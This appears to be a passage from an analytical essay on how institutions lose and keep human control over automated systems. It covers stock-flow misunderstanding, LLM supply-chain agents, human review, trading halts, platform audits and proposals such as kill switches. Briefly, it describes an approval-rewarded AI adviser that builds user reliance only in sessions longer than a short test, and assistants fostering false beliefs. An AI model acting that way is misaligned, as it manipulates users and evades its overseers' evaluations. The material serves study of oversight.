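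The task comes from Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* They gave 173 MIT students a version with a graph of people entering and leaving a shop over 30 minutes. Nearly all the students were graduates, and all had studied calculus. About 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 44% could say when the shop was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to assume that the number of people in the shop (the stock) follows the same pattern as the movement in and out (the flow).

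The same mistake can make an institution's decline look like a recovery. Suppose an agency loses ten experienced officials a year and trains four. If it reduces the number it loses to six, its managers can report a 40% improvement, but its total number of experienced officials still falls by two a year.

### What displays, training and AI change

Changing how the numbers were presented made little difference. Cronin and colleagues gave other students the 12-minute version as a line graph, a bar chart, a table or a paragraph of text. Students did best with the bar chart, with 69% and 55% correct on the two harder questions, but its lead over the line graph could have been due to chance. In another experiment, letting students leave up to an hour early once they had every answer right did not help much either. On their first try, 16% and 13% answered the two harder questions correctly, and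 they needed 4.6 attempts on average to get both right.

Teaching works better. In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman tested students several weeks into a course that spent two sessions on stocks and flows. On a similar task, 25% answered wrongly, compared with 46% of comparable students who had tried it before any teaching. The study did not test whether students would recognise such a problem outside the classroom or a year later.

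O'Neill, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?*, reviewed 32 studies in which people learned from models of complex systems. They report that people's performance and their understanding of the system are poor predictors of each other. People may get better at a simulation because they know its controls, or understand its structure and still make bad decisions. Few of the studies checked whether learning from a model improved any real decision.

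AI can improve performance without improving anyone's understanding. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in all four roles of the beer game, a supply chain simulation. The best setup cut costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students. But the same model could play very differently from run to run, even with identical instructions and customer demand. In 30 runs with GPT-5 mini, the worst run cost more than twice the average.

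These differences grew from the retailer to the factory and from week to week. Asking the model 100 times for each order and taking the most common answer did not remove them, because the models were making systematic errors, such as neglecting beer that was already on order. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites other research that found the same error in language-model agents. Long and colleagues got steadier results by training a model on the costs of the whole chain and by limiting what agents could spend. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may need less help. Still, a manager who handed ordering over to a model and watched only average costs would not see how bad an unlucky run could be.

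### Whether users know about the algorithm

Users of a social network, unlike players of the beer game, may not know that there is a system to understand. In *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015), Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 did not know an algorithm was choosing which posts they saw. Some had taken a friend's missing posts as a sign that the two of them were not very close. Like the beer players, they blamed other people for what the system had done. The researchers then showed the participants what the algorithm had left out. Months later, the participants were about as satisfied with Facebook as before, but they used it more actively and felt more in control.

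Later surveys also found large gaps in awareness. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, about half of American Facebook users said they did not understand why their feed included some posts and not others. In Norway, Gran, Booth and Bucher reported in 2021 that about three in five people had little or no awareness of algorithms. Both surveys relied on people's judgments of their own knowledge, and awareness has probably grown since. But knowing that an algorithm exists is much easier than knowing what it has done. A user of X may know that software ranks her feed without knowing that it led her to follow accounts she thinks she chose on her own.

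### Who finds out, and what they need

The first people to notice a problem in an institution often work inside it, but their superiors may ignore them, as happened with Robodebt and the Dutch childcare allowance. Outsiders can speak more freely but usually have to find the evidence first, as journalists did with RealPage's rent software.

How much outsiders can find out depends heavily on the data they can get. Researchers could study pricing software at German petrol stations because the stations' prices were public. Even so, they had to guess which stations used the software, and the first version of their study appeared about three years after it became widely available. People who sue can demand internal documents, but they first need enough evidence to start a case. An ombudsman can ask an agency for its records without going to court. But in Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's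 report on the automatic cancellations came out in 2025, three years after the law changed.

A record of where a system is used can save much of this time. Suppose a program raises rents by 2% in every building that uses it. When 5% of a city's buildings use it, the city's average rent rises by only 0.1%, which nobody would notice among ordinary changes. When half use it, the average rises by 1%. But a researcher who knows which buildings use the program can look for the full 2% from the start by comparing them with similar buildings that don't. The comparison would understate the effect if other landlords raised their rents too, so it works best early, before the program has spread.

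### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in guiding new technology. Early on, people can change a technology easily, but they can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time those effects are plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. The commission could have changed the course of motoring easily, but it had no reason to worry about suburbs reachable only by car.

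Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong, and then watching for errors, rather than relying on better forecasting. By this reasoning, an institution that notices a change late can still act in time if it has kept the change reversible.

The dilemma fits unintended changes such as the loss of the Skolts' tame herds, but it fits Robodebt less well because the government had a warning while the scheme was still easy to stop. An official who ignored a warning can also use the dilemma as an excuse, by saying afterwards that nobody could have known.

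### Measuring human influence

A good measure of people's influence could shorten the delay Collingridge described. Kulveit and colleagues call for research to estimate how far gradual disempowerment has gone. They add that people may not recognise how much influence being needed gives them, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

Kulveit and colleagues use workers' share of national income as a sign of how much the economy depends on people. Following their argument, one could use similar indicators for culture and the state. Each of these indicators could give a false alarm or miss a real loss.

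| Indicator | How it could give a false alarm | How it could miss a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of national income that goes to workers | The share falls, but people own the AI firms and decide how to spend the profits | Firms pay staff to approve decisions that the staff no longer examine |
| Share of books, news and films that AI produces | People use AI to express their own ideas | People make the works, but an algorithm decides which ones anyone sees |
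| Share of state revenue from taxes on work | Democratic institutions keep the state responsive, as in oil-rich Norway | Workers still pay tax, but software has taken over officials' discretion |

The indicators would be more useful if they were combined with each other and with a direct count of the decisions a person can still refuse or reverse. Such a count would have shown the change in Dutch student grants, where officials kept their jobs but lost their discretion.

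*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) studies individual conversations rather than whole economies. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the University of Toronto used privacy-preserving software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower users. It could leave them with false beliefs, for instance when the assistant agrees that strangers are persecuting them. Users could let the assistant make a moral judgement for them, such as whether a partner is "toxic". They could also hand over an action that ought to express their own values, as some did when they asked the assistant to write their romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send each one.

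Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers counted separately because it makes the other risks worse. On a service that handled 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 10,000 cases a day.

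The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, especially after May 2025. Changes in the assistant or in the kind of people who leave ratings could explain the rise, and the data cannot separate the two.

These figures mostly describe what could happen, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. In a few cases, users came back to say they regretted sending a message the assistant had written, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". The study could not follow a person from one conversation to another, so it would miss dependence that builds up over months of harmless exchanges. It would also miss people who lose influence without using an assistant, such as a benefit claimant whose payment a computer cancels.

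Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a mathematical measure that does follow a relationship over time. It concerns an AI that can only give advice, which seems safe because people are free to ignore it. The model tracks reliance, ε, the share of a person's choices that follow the advice:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly each message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one round, 39% after five and 60% after ten, and the rate eventually levels off at 83%.

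Oberman defines a person's power as the best result that person can guarantee whatever the adviser says. Suppose someone's best choice is worth 100 and her worst is worth nothing. If she decides alone, she can guarantee 100. If she relies on the adviser for 60% of her choices, she can guarantee an average of only 40, because the adviser could direct those choices to the worst option. Her guarantee falls even if the advice is always good, since it depends on what the adviser could do. A separate index measures her actual loss, which is lower when the advice is good.

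The model also shows how a short test can mislead. In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser rewarded for approval has an incentive to build reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15, so someone who tested it for 15 rounds would see nothing wrong.

Oberman leaves out changes in what the person wants, and the model assumes that her skills never fade. It also allows her only to obey the advice or ignore it, whereas a driver who hears an unexpected instruction might guess that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. Nobody has yet measured η or δ for real users, so the model can show how reliance might grow but not how much people have lost.

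The two approaches would give different results for some people. A driver who has followed navigation software for a year and can no longer find her way without it has lost power by Oberman's measure. *Who's in Charge?* would not count her as disempowered if she still knows where she wants to go and gets there. It treats a lost skill as harmful only when people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. The choice of approach matters for institutions because an agency that gets the results it wants from software may still be unable to correct the software when it fails.

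### Steering without full understanding

People have never fully understood their markets and bureaucracies, but they have often improved them. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials do best by comparing small changes to existing policy, trying one, and correcting what goes wrong. They don't need a complete theory, and they can agree on a policy even when they disagree about its purpose. On this view, people's failure to solve a puzzle about a shop is only weak evidence that they can't govern.

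Some evidence suggests that people can make good decisions without understanding a whole system. In the beer game, Sterman's simulated rule had costs a tenth of the players', though it used no demand forecast and no model of the whole supply chain. Each week it ordered enough to replace what customers took and to close any gap in stock, taking into account the beer already on order. O'Neill and colleagues cite research by Gary and Wood in which people who understood a few key feedback loops made good decisions without understanding the rest. Fu and Gonzalez found that players of the beer game improved significantly with practice.

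Institutions seldom get that practice, because a government cannot rerun a benefits scheme with the same claimants. People also correct errors best when they quickly see the results of each correction. Sterman contrasts the hungry diner with someone hammering a nail, who can see after every blow whether to strike again. STOC can revise its rules after each year's conference, but a government that stops training officials may not find out for a decade that it needed them.

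Even a timely signal is useful only if it reflects what people care about. The price of tin did so in Hayek's example. A prediction model's accuracy may not, because accurate forecasts can hide the feedback loop that produces them. The user ratings in *Who's in Charge?* are another poor signal. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering them. The paper also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. Some users may want to be told what to do, but a company that used approval ratings alone to correct its assistant could make the problem worse with each correction.

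## Controls that have been tried: human review, trading halts and audits

Even people with a reliable signal can fail to correct a process if they have too few ways to respond or too little time. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances it must cancel, which he called the law of requisite variety.

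Suppose something pushes the hour hand of a clock forward by any whole number of hours from 0 to 11, and a controller has to return it to 12. A controller that can turn the hand back by any of those amounts always succeeds. One that can turn it back only by 0, 4 or 8 hours will sometimes leave it at 1, 2 or 3. With *D* disturbances and *R* responses, at least *D*/*R* different results remain, however well the controller chooses. Here that minimum is 12/3 = 4.

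The arithmetic assumes that the same response to two different disturbances gives two different results, which is often untrue. *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's law a limited tautology and warns that designers who treat it as a general truth may miss other options. The law doesn't prove that a regulator needs as many rules as there are programs to regulate.

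The law is still useful because it draws attention to the disturbances as well as the controller. If the clock hand could move only by 0, 4 or 8 hours, three responses would be enough. The limits on the data that rent software may use simplify a process in this way. Slowing a process helps for a different reason. An operator who needs 30 seconds to choose a correction will miss 60 steps of a process running at 120 steps a minute. If the process stops for five minutes, the same operator can make ten corrections before it resumes.

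### Human review of single decisions

European law relies heavily on people to check automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply, such as when the person consents, but she can then still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Developers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

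*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two experiments on how automated advice affects people's decisions. In a simulated flight task, Skitka and colleagues (1999) found that people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had the automation. Green and Chen (2019) gave people a file on a defendant awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score anchored on it, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions widened.

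In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies of this kind and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He thought the policies made things worse, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can also blame the person who approved the decision. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

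Later evidence suggests the result depends a good deal on the reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays small sums for quick tasks, to make decisions in which they had no stake or expertise. The studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker bias or none. The counts are rough, since the survey divides the nine studies into subgroups that add up to ten, but they make it doubtful that people always defer to machines.

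Experiments don't settle how reviewers behave in an office, where they may have a queue of cases and have seen the software be right many times. A short experiment can miss changes that come with repeated use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives advice on designing trials to address this problem. Even expert doctors in Poland found fewer growths without AI after several months of working with it.

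Human review also introduces errors, because reviewers overturn some correct decisions. If a program makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong, a reviewer who mistakenly overturns 2% of the correct ones adds 19 errors.

| Review | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Careful (catches 60% of errors) | 30 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
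| Hurried (catches 20% of errors) | 10 | 40 | 19 | 59 |

Hurried review is worse than no review. Careful review helps, but reviewing all of the roughly 1,000 cases at ten minutes each takes 167 hours. If half the errors fall among 100 unusual cases that the agency can identify in advance, carefully reviewing only those cases takes a tenth of the time and leaves about 37 wrong decisions.

Review is most likely to help when the reviewer has few cases, enough time and the authority to overrule the program, and especially when she can also find out something the program doesn't know, for instance by phoning the applicant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds two tests of real control. The system's behaviour must respond to a person's reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. An official who approves 400 decisions in an eight-hour day,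 one every 72 seconds, may pass neither test even though her name is on every file.

An agency can instead have someone supervise many decisions without approving each one. This makes a large volume of decisions manageable, but the supervisor notices harm to individuals late. Both arrangements are also designed for programs that produce a result for a person to judge. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, some of them irreversible, before it produces a recognizable result.

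### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In financial markets, decisions come too fast for anyone to review each one. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The official report, by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the start of the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's account of the sequence.

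| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:45 | The program sold about 35,000 contracts while the price fell rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level that morning, and an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini |
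| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price steadied and then rose |
| 2:40–3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini was almost back where it had been before the fall |

The selling program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If alarmed traders doubled the volume, it would try to sell 3,600. This is a reinforcing loop, because panic makes people trade more and the program sold faster when trading increased.

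Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade to identify the buyers. Fifteen high-frequency trading accounts, which buy and resell within moments, normally took part in about a third of the volume. But together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so the two groups could not absorb a sale of 75,000. Just before the safeguard stopped trading, the high-frequency accounts sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. Their pattern of trading during the fall was statistically much the same as on the three previous days, which suggests that a crash could happen even when the fastest programs behaved as usual.

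During the five-second pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out none. It then reopened with an auction. The price stopped falling as soon as the pause ended, though nobody can show what would have happened without it.

The pause applied only to the futures exchange. CME Group, which runs that exchange and had an interest in showing that its market worked, points out that shares such as Procter & Gamble and 3M continued to fall. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several of them, starting between 24 seconds and five minutes after the E-mini's low. Orders then went to other venues, which may have had fewer buyers, so prices kept falling there.

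The cause is still in dispute. The data company Nanex argued that the mutual fund's program never placed orders that would execute immediately, which would make it less likely to have caused the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen examined the program's trades and found that about half of its orders would execute immediately. They also suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he meant to cancel. Even if those orders were illegal, they are unlikely to have caused the crash, because the large sale in a nervous market fits the data without them.

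The regulators' staff published a preliminary report after 12 days and the joint report on 1 October, according to the CFTC (2010). The joint report came 148 days after a crash that had lasted minutes. The safeguard worked much sooner because the exchange had decided in advance which price movements were too large, so nobody needed to know the cause before it could act.

### Limit up-limit down

Regulators first introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. In April 2011, according to the SEC, the exchanges and their partners filed a plan to replace these with a system called limit up-limit down. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes how it worked at that time. Each share had a reference price based on its average price over the last five minutes. Large companies' shares could not trade more than 5% above or below it, or 10%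 near the start and end of the day. If the reference price was $100, for example, the lower limit was usually $95. If the cheapest offer to sell then stayed at $95 for 15 seconds, trading stopped for at least five minutes on every exchange and off-exchange venue, so orders could no longer move to another venue as they had during the flash crash.

Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, brief price reversals were rarer under the new rule than before individual shares had any circuit breakers. They also found some evidence that the rule worked better than the breakers it replaced. Its designers wanted fewer reversals, but comparing two periods can't fully separate the rule's effect from other changes in the market.

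The rule worked badly on the morning of 24 August 2015, when fears about the Chinese economy set off heavy selling. Trading paused in 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets traded like a single share. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counts 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, about four per affected product. It reports that, according to the SEC, trading rules and opening procedures had made matters worse.

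Pauses can cause problems for such funds because a fund's price normally stays close to the value of its assets only while traders can buy one and sell the other. If either is paused, a trader cannot complete both trades and has reason to hold back. Gerig and Murphy found that funds were much more likely to pause if their trading volume had jumped or if orders had disappeared from the market. Funds that followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as those that followed it least. In the sample they studied in detail, 180 of the 231 funds that paused had their first pause in the opening 15 minutes, even though the limits were twice as wide then.

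A later amendment changed the first reference price for securities that had no trade in the opening auction. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan* that pauses became more than 75% less frequent, so many earlier pauses had probably come from a poor starting price rather than a dangerous market. The plan's operators still count pauses every year and compare them with the year before (LULD Operating Committee, *LULD 2025 Annual Report*), which gives them a chance to find such faults.

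Market-wide circuit breakers stop all American stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% or 13% in a day, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. In March 2020, when the pandemic reached Western economies, the 7% breaker stopped trading four times. The MWCB Working Group reviewed these halts and concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Sceptical economists argue that a pause can postpone a fall without preventing it. Traders may also rush to sell when they expect a halt, causing the fall it was meant to stop.

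### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

A trading halt can slow programs down without anyone examining how they work. The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that their services create, including those from their recommendation algorithms. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children. Platforms must then take what the law calls reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can demand internal data and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

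The Act also lets outsiders look for risks that the platform has missed. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data if they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and want to study systemic risks. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Such access could have helped the researchers who studied X's feed, because they could see only some of their participants' feeds. The Act separately requires platforms to give researchers access to some public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so.

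By late 2026 the Commission had many cases under way but few final results on how platforms rank content. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an overview for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the Commission as testing platforms' risk assessments, focusing mainly on children's safety and addictive design. *EU Commission* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the Commission found in July that Instagram and Facebook broke the law with features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations.

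In November the European Commission told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" that could expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The European Commission (2026) describes them as preliminary in its summary of the month, so TikTok can respond before any final decision. The Commission opened its investigation, which covered such rabbit holes, in February 2024. TikTok can change its algorithm in a day, but the Commission's preliminary view of it took more than two and a half years.

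Some platforms have changed their design. TikTok's Lite app had a programme that rewarded users for watching videos. In August 2024, 105 days after the Commission opened a case, TikTok committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently. In November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make it easier for Instagram and Facebook users to report illegal content and make complaints (EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026)). The online shop Temu received a €200 million fine after the Commission accused it of failing to keep illegal products off its site. In October the EU backed Temu's plan to correct the problem, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).

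These changes removed a feature, improved a complaints process or dealt with illegal goods. The Act has affected ranking more directly by requiring large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on a profile of the user. TikTok and Meta introduced such feeds in 2023. But an alternative feed helps only people who choose it, and in the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off did not undo its earlier influence on which accounts people followed. Whether the Act can change the default feed depends largely on cases that were still open at the end of November 2026.

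### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried a much lighter form of audit. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of software that substantially helps them choose whom to hire or promote. They must publish the results and tell applicants that they use the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of every 100 men and 38 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 38/50, or 0.76. In federal discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common reason to investigate. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a lower ratio and keep using the software without violating it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

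For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies when a score is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules a conclusion based on other factors. Two firms with identical software can therefore have different duties, and a firm can avoid an audit by giving the score slightly less weight.

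The 18 published audits are consistent with a compliance rate anywhere from 5%, if all 391 employers used software that the law covers, to 100%, if only those 18 did. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem, since outsiders without the power to inspect an employer can't tell whether it failed to publish a required audit or didn't need one.

Employers also have a reason not to publish. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost far more. This may help explain why nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. Employers with poor results may have kept the audits private, stopped using the software or decided that the law didn't apply to their companies.

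The city's enforcement depended on complaints from applicants, who seldom know what software an employer uses. 75% of state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department in charge, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. The department has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the software.

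The European law avoids the worst of these weaknesses. A platform's duties depend on how many users it has, so it cannot escape them by describing its software differently. The Commission can also investigate without a complaint. But each platform writes the first assessment of its own risks, so it keeps some of the same freedom to decide what counts as a problem.

### What each control can reach

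The controls differ in what they show people, how quickly they work and how much they can change.

| Control | What people can see | Speed | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | One case and whatever the reviewer can find out about it | Minutes, or months if it follows an appeal | That decision |
| Trading halt | Prices and orders, but not their cause | Seconds | The pace of a whole market, but not the programs in it |
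| Digital Services Act | A whole platform, if the regulator or researchers get the data | Months to years | The platform's design |
| New York City's audits | Selection rates at employers that publish them | Once a year | Nothing directly, though bad publicity or a lawsuit may follow |

Human review of individual decisions can improve the process behind them only if someone collects the results. Tribunal rulings on Robodebt, for example, corrected single debts but not the rule used to calculate them. An agency could find faulty rules by counting how often reviewers overturn the decisions each rule produces.

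Trading halts are fast partly because their designers can easily agree on the aim. Hardly anyone wants shares to trade at 60% below their price a few minutes earlier. It is harder to decide which posts a feed should recommend or how many benefit claims an official should refuse, and a regulator has to decide that before it can choose what should trigger a halt.

Limits on individual shares also miss slow changes, because the reference price moves with the market. A share that lost half a percent every minute would lose about a quarter of its value in an hour without reaching a 5% limit. The market-wide breakers avoid this by comparing prices with the previous day's close. A benefits agency would need a similar fixed baseline, such as how often officials granted exceptions before the agency started using the software, and would have to record it while those officials were still deciding cases.

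## Proposals for keeping institutions under human direction

An agency has to record such a baseline before anything goes wrong, and several larger proposals also depend on acting early. Some would limit what organisations may hand over to machines. Others would preserve people's ability to take back decisions, help the public decide what it wants, or continuously monitor combined effects. Nobody has tried any of them on a whole economy or state. Kulveit and colleagues list many of these remedies in their work on gradual disempowerment, but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

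### Limits on what machines may decide and own

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets and participation in markets, and tax AI revenue progressively. The tax would fund redistribution and subsidies for human work in important sectors.

Such a subsidy becomes harder to fund as AI gets cheaper. Suppose a firm can have a task done by a person for $50 or by AI for $30. A 20% tax raises the price of AI to $36, so the firm still prefers AI. A $14 subsidy would make the person cost the same, and the $6 of tax on each AI task could fund enough subsidies to keep people in about 30% of tasks. If the price of AI falls to $3, the tax brings in 60 cents per AI task and the subsidy has to rise to $46.40. The tax can then keep people in only about 1% of tasks, unless the government raises the rate or AI takes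 on so many new tasks that revenue grows anyway.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that such limits sacrifice value, and that firms gain more by evading them when the sacrifice is larger. A company could satisfy an oversight rule by paying a manager to sign whatever the software recommends. Countries have a similar temptation: if only some accept the limits, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard the limits mostly as stopgaps, which need international coordination to work at all.

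A law requiring humans to make certain decisions also has to specify which ones. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, propose a "non-delegable core" of government decisions. It covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or call for moral judgement that nobody could specify in advance. People would have to make these decisions themselves, rather than supervise a system or review its output afterwards.

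They hold that authority over citizens must rest with someone whom others can punish, remove or overrule, which nobody can do to a program. It is not enough that people wrote the program's rules, because those people could not foresee these cases. Their argument does not assume that people decide better than software. They accept that software can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest.

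This settles who should answer for a decision, but it doesn't ensure that the decision is good. If officials get 6% of 100,000 cases wrong and software gets 4% wrong, leaving the cases to officials produces 2,000 extra errors. Engin and colleagues also describe a paradox in which better performance makes a system harder to second-guess and increases the pressure to defer to it. An official with 72 seconds for each case would take the blame without a real chance to judge. A law on human decisions would therefore also have to limit caseloads, which would cost the agency money every year.

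### Keeping the ability to go back

A law can let software make decisions but require that people be able to take over. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). That would help if a single system became dangerous, but a benefits agency that has lost its caseworkers would also need another way to provide benefits after the software stops.

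In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in errors by pilots flying manually, and encouraged airlines to have them fly by hand more often. An agency that uses software to decide cases could similarly keep its staff in practice by having them decide a random sample themselves. Suppose the agency decides 10,000 cases a week, and its staff decide 200 of them without seeing the software's answer. At half an hour each, this takes 100 hours a week, or about three full-time officials. The agency would also learn how often the software and experienced staff disagree. If the software failed, those three officials could handle only 2% of the normal load, so the agency would have to decide beforehand which claimants came first and who would train extra staff.

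Sahoo, whose model of declining institutional capacity assumes a point beyond which rebuilding is too expensive, estimates how long various measures would postpone it.

| Measures | Years until the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 18 ± 3 |
| Formal channels for contesting AI decisions, and a minimum of attention for issues with large consequences | 25 ± 4 |
| Separate funding for institutions that work on prevention | 38 ± 5 |
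| The full package | Capacity recovers |

The separate funding would come from constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change, so that they could not be used up in a crisis. The full package would also require people to deliberate on high-impact choices. It would add regional and generational forums on values, and barriers between the economy, politics and culture, such as capital controls and limits on corporate political speech. Sahoo accepts that all this is wasteful, but considers slowness useful because it keeps people in practice.

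The numbers are not evidence that the measures work. Sahoo's equations contain no term for any of them, so the delays depend on assumptions that the paper does not state. If capacity falls by a constant percentage each year, extending 18 years to 38 requires assuming that protected budgets cut that percentage by about half. The recovery also contradicts Sahoo's equation, in which capacity can never rise. Protecting a training budget from emergencies is sensible even without the model, but nobody knows how many years it would delay the decline.

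Expiry dates limit an agency's authority to use a program. If permission ends after five years, the program's defenders have to justify it again, whereas normally its critics have to find the votes to remove it. In the Netherlands, this could have made politicians debate the automation of student grants as a whole. But renewal can become a formality. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. With software, a parliament may have no real choice, since it cannot let a program lapse if nobody is left to do its work. An expiry date therefore requires keeping staff who can take over the work.

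### Settling what people want

None of these measures determines what an institution should aim for. In *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan argued that human oversight of single systems does not address this problem. A pilot supervising an autopilot has an aim that everyone on board shares, whereas people disagree about what a news feed or a fleet of driverless cars should do. Rahwan describes his alternative as a human in the loop plus a social contract. People would have to agree on how to trade one value against another and on who gains and who loses, and then check that the system follows the agreement.

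He compares this to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would prevent every accident, but nobody wants it, so regulators look for a balance that society will accept and keep adjusting it. Cars that favour their passengers' safety may put pedestrians at greater risk. That balance can be hidden in design choices, which are much harder to find than a posted speed limit, and it may also change as the software learns.

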